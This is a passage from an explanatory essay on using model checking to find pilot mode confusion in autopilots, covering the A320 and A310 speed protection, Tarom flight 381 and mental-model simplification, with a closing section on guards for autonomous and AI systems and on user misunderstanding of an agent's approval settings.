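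Their description initially lets the aircraft's altitude and airspeed change to any value at each step. A separate state machine, called a synchronous observer, sets the variable `ok` to false if a step breaks one of the relations. The search disregards any run in which `ok` is false. The analyst can make the aircraft more realistic just by adding relations to the observer. Another observer raises an alarm if the altitude increases by more than 90 feet in one step while the pilots' mental model is in its "descend" state. The search then checks that no run in which `ok` stays true raises the alarm.

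Murphi can't visit every state when altitude can be any real number. Bass and colleagues instead used SAL, a set of model checkers from SRI, to turn the search into a problem of solving formulas. Rushby (2016), in *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions*, sets out the general form. For sequences of two steps, the formula is:

`I(s0) and T(s0, s1) and T(s1, s2) and not (P(s0) and P(s1) and P(s2))`

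Here `I` describes the permitted starting states, `T` the permitted steps and `P` the property. Any values of the three states `s0`, `s1` and `s2` that make the formula true are an error trace. An SMT solver, which can reason about logic and real-number arithmetic together, looks for these values. SAL tries one step, then two, and so on, in this case up to 20. This search is good at finding faults, but if it finds none, a longer sequence might still contain one. Ruling that out requires a proof by induction.

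### An absurd trace and a better one

Bass and colleagues applied this method to the A320's old speed protection. They did not know the real limits, so they chose speed limits of 400 with the flaps retracted and 180 with them extended. SAL found a violation within a fraction of a second, but the aircraft behaved absurdly in that scenario. They added relations and ran the search again.

| Step | Mode in first trace | Airspeed | Altitude | Mode in refined trace | Airspeed | Altitude |
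|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | other | 200 | 3,000 | other | 200 | 3,000 |
| 2 | V/S FPA | 401 | 3,000 | V/S FPA | 201 | 2,989 |
| 3 | OP CLB | 180 | 3,000 | V/S FPA | 200 | 2,988 |
| 4 | OP CLB | 0 | 3,000 | OP CLB | 201 | 2,989 |
| 5 | OP CLB | 0 | 3,091 | OP CLB | 200 | 2,990 |
| 6 | | | | OP CLB | 190 | 3,291 |

In both traces, the pilots intend to descend from step 2 onwards and have extended the flaps by step 3. In the first trace, speed protection activates because the airspeed jumps from 200 to 401 in one step. Later the aircraft climbs with zero airspeed. The description allowed this because none of its relations involved airspeed, and the solver returns any values that satisfy the formula.

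The new relations limit changes in airspeed to 10 per step and tie altitude more closely to pitch. The airspeed now stays near 200, and extending the flaps causes the overspeed by lowering the speed limit from 400 to 180. The selected altitude of 3,291 feet is above the aircraft, so the autopilot enters open climb. Crow and colleagues described this sequence in 2000.

The refined trace is still not realistic. In its last step the aircraft gains 301 feet at a pitch angle of a fiftieth of a degree, which is possible because the relations set a minimum rate of climb but no maximum. The rule that airspeed changes by at most 10 also assumes that each step is short, whereas the rule that positive pitch means rising altitude holds over any interval. Bass and colleagues acknowledge that some added relations make the model of the aircraft more accurate, while others only steer the search towards a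 preferred trace. They knew which incident they were looking for, but the designer of a new autopilot would have to decide without that help whether an absurd trace pointed to a real problem. Bass and colleagues propose replaying promising traces in a detailed simulator.

### Tarom flight 381

Their real-life example is Tarom flight 381, an Airbus A310 with similar speed protection, which was approaching Paris Orly from Bucharest on 24 September 1994 with 186 people on board. In their account, the mode change surprised the pilots, who disconnected the autopilot but left the autothrottle engaged. But according to the official report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau (*Report on the incident on 24 September 1994 during approach to Orly*), the captain had disconnected both autopilots almost a minute before the mode change and was flying by hand.

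The crew had selected 4,000 feet in case they abandoned the landing, although the published procedure gave 2,000. At about 1,700 feet they set the flaps to 20 degrees, which immediately lowered the speed limit from 210 to 195 knots. The aircraft exceeded the new limit by two knots for about two seconds. This changed the mode from vertical speed to climb, and the autothrottle began to increase thrust.

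With the autopilots off, the mode change could not raise the nose by itself, and the captain at first kept the aircraft descending. Then the horizontal stabiliser, which trims the aircraft in pitch, moved to its full nose-up position. The BEA thinks the captain probably pressed the trim switch by accident, perhaps because the autopilot disconnect button was in that position on the BAC 1-11 he used to fly. He also pushed the throttles to maximum. The nose rose to 60 degrees, and the aircraft climbed to 4,100 feet, slowed to 35 knots and stalled. The crew regained control about 800 feet above the ground, and nobody was hurt.

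The BEA says the direct causes were the trim movement and the rapid increase in thrust, which both followed a mode change the crew had not understood. During the incident, the captain said, "Hey, its doing a go around." The flight confirms that the mode logic in the 2011 description could surprise a crew, but unlike in the refined trace, the autopilot did not fly an unwanted climb. The BEA adds that an active autopilot would have raised the nose, which would also have surprised the crew.

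Rushby later studied the same incident with Gabriel Gelman and Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, combining model checking with a simulation of both the pilots and the aircraft. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013), they report that the case shows why model checking alone has difficulty with such systems. In the fuller study, *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (2014), they found the Tarom surprise with both methods, but the simulation also revealed further surprises in the same speed protection logic.

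This result qualifies Rushby's preference for a complete search of a crude model, because even a complete search finds only violations of the property the analyst chose. The 2011 alarm, for example, goes off only when the aircraft climbs strongly while the pilots intend to descend. It would miss an unexpected surge of thrust while the aircraft was still descending, which is how the surprise on flight 381 began.

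## How sound the mental models are, and what follows for overseeing autonomous systems

A search with Murphi can be no better than the mental model it uses. Rushby relied on generic mental models because he held that most reported surprises come from designs that no plausible model fits. In 2001 he added the aim of using what psychologists know about mental models in general to force the design into a form that a simple model can describe accurately.

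A generic mental model is more useful for showing that an autopilot can surprise pilots than for showing that it can't. If no simple mental model fits an autopilot, as on the 737, it hardly matters which one a given pilot holds. But an autopilot that fits a simple mental model can still surprise a pilot who holds a different one, and a pilot with a perfect mental model can still press the wrong button. Joshi and colleagues cite an Australian survey, published in 1999, in which 73% of 1,268 pilots said they had inadvertently selected a wrong mode. That figure doesn't show what share of surprises begin with such slips, so it doesn't refute Rushby's claim about "most" surprises. His three analyses can't confirm the claim either, because he and his colleagues chose autopilots that were already known to surprise people.

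Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, offer a more modest defence. Any written description of a mental model will be imperfect, whether it comes from interviews or from a manual, but a problem found in one may recur with other people, and this is reason enough to look for its cause. They also point out that mental models change, because users learn, forget, and concentrate during a task on the knowledge that seems relevant.

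### How experience simplifies a mental model

Rushby turned to Denis Javaux for an account of forgetting. Javaux proposes that training gives operators fairly detailed and precise mental models, which experience then simplifies through two processes.

In frequential simplification, operators forget transitions that rarely happen, or conditions that rarely make a difference. The A320's change to open climb is an example of a forgotten transition. The folk model of the 737 looks like an example of a forgotten condition, since it is the real rule without the exception for altitudes behind the start of Capture.

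In inferential simplification, operators merge similar rules into one prototype and lose the differences between them. Rushby gives no example, but an MD-88 pilot could easily do this with the rules for the vertical speed wheel before and during ALT CAP. The pilot would remember that the wheel changes the rate of climb, but forget that during ALT CAP it also cancels the levelling-off.

Rushby built a design procedure on these two processes:

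1. Describe the planned automation as a formal model, a simulation or running code.
2. Write an initial mental model, based on the instruction manual or taken directly from the design.
3. Compare the two with a model checker. If they disagree, change the design and the mental model and try again.
4. Apply Javaux's two simplifications to the mental model.
5. Compare the simplified mental model with the design. If they disagree, change the design and repeat the earlier steps.

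The repaired desk lamp shows why the second comparison is needed. It passed the first, which assumed an owner who knew about the timer. But suppose the owner rarely leaves the lamp on for an hour and has forgotten the timer. After a press and a timeout, the lamp is in standby but is still lit in the owner's simplified mental model, so the invariant fails after two events. The designer could fix this by removing the timer or by making the lamp dim for a minute before it goes out.

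If a design passes both comparisons, the training manual can be based on the simplified mental model. Rushby also suggests using the model's size as a measure of the system's complexity. If even the simplest adequate mental model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. An airline could check a mental model of the A320 against the A340 to find what pilots moving between the two need to relearn.

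In 2001 all this depended on a program for step 4 that Rushby asked his readers to imagine. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of the field by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reports that Javaux did investigate an automated method. The method starts with everything an operator needs to know and lets the rarely used parts decay. The resulting mental models lead to mode confusion in an autopilot under rare conditions. With a new design, however, somebody has to estimate before any aircraft has flown how often each transition will occur, and if the estimate is wrong, the method would remove the wrong rules.

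### What seven experts thought pilots need to know

Javaux also looked for the "minimal safe mental model" of the A340 autopilot, the least a pilot can know about it and still operate it safely, in a study for Airbus that Crow and colleagues describe. He wrote a questionnaire covering 268 possible mode transition scenarios, based on a reverse-engineered description of the autopilot. Seven Airbus instructors and test pilots rated how important it is for a pilot to know each condition for a transition, from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important).

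One of the transitions engages both autopilots together. The experts gave an average rating of only 1.5 to two of its conditions, that the aircraft's pitch is between −10 and 22 degrees and that its bank is below 40 degrees. A cut-off of 2.5, the middle of the scale, removes both. The remaining conditions are that the pilot has pushed both autopilot buttons, the speed is within its limits, and the approach mode is armed or engaged.

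The ratings converged on some transitions and differed widely on others, where an average can be misleading. If four of seven experts rated a condition 4 and the other three rated it 1, the average would be 2.7 and the condition would be kept. If just one of the four changed their rating to 1, the average would fall to 2.3 and the condition would be dropped. The experts said they had searched their memories for incidents in which ignorance of a condition threatened safety. Crow and colleagues think this method is likely to miss interesting cases, and say it missed the A320's open climb surprise.

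They propose putting the ratings into the Murphi description, so that an analyst can raise or lower the cut-off and find the simplest mental model that still matches the autopilot, but they do not report having done this. Heymann and Degani went further and proposed an algorithm that needs no ratings. As Bolton and colleagues explain, the analyst decides which groups of machine states the operator must be able to tell apart, and the algorithm merges the states within each group as far as it can without creating inconsistencies. The analyst can therefore calculate what pilots need to know instead of guessing what they believe, though the algorithm does not show whether pilots will learn and remember it.

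### Attention, goals and the senses

Rushby's mental models represent what a pilot believes, but not how much attention the pilot can spare or how hard a rule is to recall. He acknowledges that he models only some aspects of cognition, and mentions techniques that cover more, such as Interacting Cognitive Subsystems, which examines the mental resources needed to use an interface. He thinks these techniques help to find error-prone procedures, like the complicated steps for entering a new flight plan, but don't seem to address mode confusion. His own method can include a memory lapse, as with the forgetful MD-88 pilot, but only as something that may happen at any time, so it can't represent lapses becoming more likely when the pilot is busy.

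Rushby notes that mental models of automation may not be state machines at all. Operators may instead remember sequences of actions that achieve particular goals, and he cites some experimental support for this. He suggests that the better operators understand a system, the closer their models may be to state machines. The difference hardly matters in the MD-88 example, because a captain who knows only a sequence of actions for reaching 5,000 feet will be just as surprised when the aircraft flies through that altitude.

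A goal-based analysis searches for points where the machine blocks the user from reaching a goal, and it can directly find some that a comparison of modes might not. Bolton and colleagues describe an example from Bredereke's work on telephones. A caller puts one person on hold, dials an emergency number, and then wants to put the emergency operator on hold to pass on advice, but a safety feature prevents anyone from putting an emergency call on hold. Bolton and colleagues found no study that directly compares goal-based analysis with Rushby's approach.

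*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) reports that Hourizi and Johnson question whether avoiding mode confusion would by itself reduce the number of crashes. They think the underlying problem is a "knowledge gap" that arises when users fail to perceive what they need to track the mode. Users also tend to notice whatever confirms their existing belief about the mode.

In 1992, an A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the crew intended to descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, probably because the crew, busy with a late change of path, had confused the vertical speed and flight path angle modes. A model checker could establish whether the cockpit display distinguishes the two modes, but not whether a busy crew will notice the difference. On the 737,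 by contrast, no display kept the altitude that the pilots needed, so better perception would not have been enough.

Bredereke and Lankenau's own remedy is to describe the machine, the user's senses and the mental model separately. They write `REQ` for the behaviour of the machine and its surroundings, `SENS` for the senses and `MMOD` for the mental model. What the user perceives is then `SENS(REQ)`. The user is safe from surprise if two conditions hold:

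`traces(SENS(REQ)) ⊆ traces(MMOD)`

`failures(SENS(REQ)) ⊆ failures(MMOD)`

A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that may be refused after it. The first condition means that the user never perceives anything the mental model rules out, and the second means that everything the mental model requires does happen. For instance, after someone dials a number, a telephone must give either an alert tone or a busy tone, and it must not start ringing itself. A mode confusion occurs when the safety-relevant parts of the descriptions break either condition.

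This definition allows for users who know that they don't know something. In Rushby's searches, the pilot always has a definite belief, which is either right or wrong. Under this definition, a 737 pilot who knows that the aircraft might either turn back or keep climbing would not count as confused. But a user who expects nothing in particular can never be surprised, so an analyst still has to decide what the user ought to be able to predict.

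The user's senses also play a smaller part in practice than in the definition. Bredereke and Lankenau tried their approach on Rolland, a wheelchair robot that can detect a wall behind it when its user can't. But before running the model checker, they make sure that the user's senses lose no relevant information, and then merge the senses into the description of the machine. They therefore run the search on the assumption that the user notices everything relevant.

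Bredereke and Lankenau's case for separating the machine from the mental model is stronger. Bettina Buth had compared Murphi with FDR, a tool that checks one description against another, and preferred FDR partly because it keeps the two apart. Rushby's MD-88 description combines them in single rules, so the guard on the capture button hid an assumption about what the pilot knows. With two separate descriptions, the analyst would have had to state that assumption. Bredereke and Lankenau report that Rushby has since acknowledged the need for separation and the advantages of tools like FDR.

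Degani and Heymann already worked this way, drawing separate diagrams of the machine and the mental model and searching their combination for states that indicate a mismatch. Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, left the pilot out and tried to prove statements such as "no mode changes without a command from the crew", and each failed proof gave them a list of exceptions. Bolton and colleagues note that without a model of the operator, it isn't clear that a violation would confuse anyone. They add that including one makes the analysis scale less well, and that the published examples of this approach have been fairly simple.

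### Rushby's later work on autonomous systems

The papers from 1999 to 2002 do not discuss machine learning. By 2018 Rushby was working on what American aviation calls "increasingly autonomous" aircraft systems, which use machine learning to assist with flying but are not fully autonomous. Such a system would typically help one pilot fly while the other sleeps on a long flight.

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA that Rushby co-wrote, warns that the system's assessment of the aircraft's state may come to differ from the humans'. It adds that the safety of present automation depends on handing control to a human when something goes wrong. With fewer people in the cockpit, the automation will have to handle more of these situations itself.

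In such handovers, Rushby writes in the slides *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, current automation "dumps a difficult situation in the pilot's lap, without warning". Human pilots use a fixed exchange, "your airplane" and "my airplane", and he thinks automation should do at least as much. He also wants it to have a theory of mind, a model of what the pilot believes. In an emergency people are often fixed on a wrong idea, and the system would use this model to work out which explanation might correct them. This proposal concedes a good deal to Hourizi and Johnson. It also moves the comparison of beliefs with reality from the design stage to the flight itself, although the slides only outline how that would work.

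Such a comparison needs an accurate account of reality, which is harder to get from a learned system. In the early analyses, the autopilot's state machine was the standard, and any mismatch counted as a surprise for the pilot. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that an autonomous vehicle acts on a model of its surroundings built by machine learning, and argue that nobody can assure the model's accuracy. If the vehicle and its driver disagree, either could be wrong.

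Testing can't settle the matter either. In his slides, Rushby puts the operational life of all airliners of one type at about a billion hours, but manufacturers can test for only about 100,000. Without some other reason to trust it, a system that has run for 100,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of lasting another 100,000.

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and Rushby therefore want engineers to stop relying on the learned part. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they apply this view to systems ranging from autonomous vehicles to large language models. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call aligning opaque AI models, that is, giving them the aims their developers want, an intractable problem. They argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and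 surround them with guards that check their outputs while the system runs. A guard can be conventional software, or a different AI system where conventional software can't do the job. They admit that this is hardest for general-purpose agents, because it isn't easy to specify a correct answer to an open-ended request.

The A320's speed protection was a guard in this sense, and it surprised crews even when it worked as designed. Adding a guard to an AI system likewise adds another automatic change of behaviour that the human supervisor has to understand.

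### What carries over to AI agents and driver assistance

A learned system has no short list of modes that an analyst could write into Murphi, but the software around it often does. An AI agent that works on someone's computer may have permission settings, a procedure for handing a task back, and a display of what it is doing. The claim that Rushby's method applies to these parts is inferred from his work on autopilots, but a small invented example shows how it would work.

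Suppose an agent asks before it deletes a file unless the user has switched on automatic approval. Automatic approval stays on until the user switches it off, but the user assumes that it lasts only for the current task. The invariant is that the user expects to be asked exactly when the agent will ask.

| Event | Automatic approval | User expects to be asked | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | off | yes | holds |
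| user switches on automatic approval | on | no | holds |
| task ends | on | yes | fails |

On the next task, the agent may delete files without asking, even though the user expects it to ask. The designer could make the approval expire when the task ends or show the setting beside every new request. The search can find this fault without any information about how the agent chooses its actions, so it can't show whether the agent will choose to delete anything.

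Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, did a similar analysis of the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. They found 23 transitions whose outcome the standard left open, so two cars built to it could behave differently. In another check, they found 52 transitions that violated at least one of their conditions for keeping the driver informed. They don't think designers should remove every such ambiguity, because a car that reports everything would tell its driver too much.

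People can also misjudge what the automation is able to do, whatever mode it is in. Rushby lists three fatal crashes of Tesla and Uber cars as "Level 2 used as Level 4". At Level 2 a human driver must supervise the car constantly, while at Level 4 the car can drive itself without supervision under certain conditions. A correct diagram of the car's modes would not have shown those drivers which obstacles the car would fail to recognise. Rushby's remedy is again a guard, which checks only that nothing is in the way. He thinks guards would "surely" have prevented the crashes, which is a confident claim for an idea he also says needs research. He acknowledges that false alarms would be a danger as well as a nuisance.

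It is also hard to predict how well the human will supervise. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider the human much harder to model than the machine or its environment. Engineers have traditionally left operators out of safety analyses except as a safeguard against other failures, although, as Wang and Pinto put it, "humans fail too". Trust, boredom and vigilance all affect performance but are hard to define precisely or measure. Bolton and colleagues describe one result, automation bias, in which people come to depend on automation and check its information less carefully. A state machine can include a supervisor who misses a warning, but it gives no estimate of how often this will happen.

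The US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.1302, in force since 2013, requires the operationally relevant behaviour of cockpit equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to allow the crew to intervene. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act calls for high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their capacities and limitations and staying aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Rushby's method fits the aviation rule closely, since an autopilot that matches a simple mental model in every reachable state is predictable in a plain sense. Under Article 14, the method could provide evidence about controls, handovers and displays, but only trials with people could show whether supervisors understand the limitations of a learned system.
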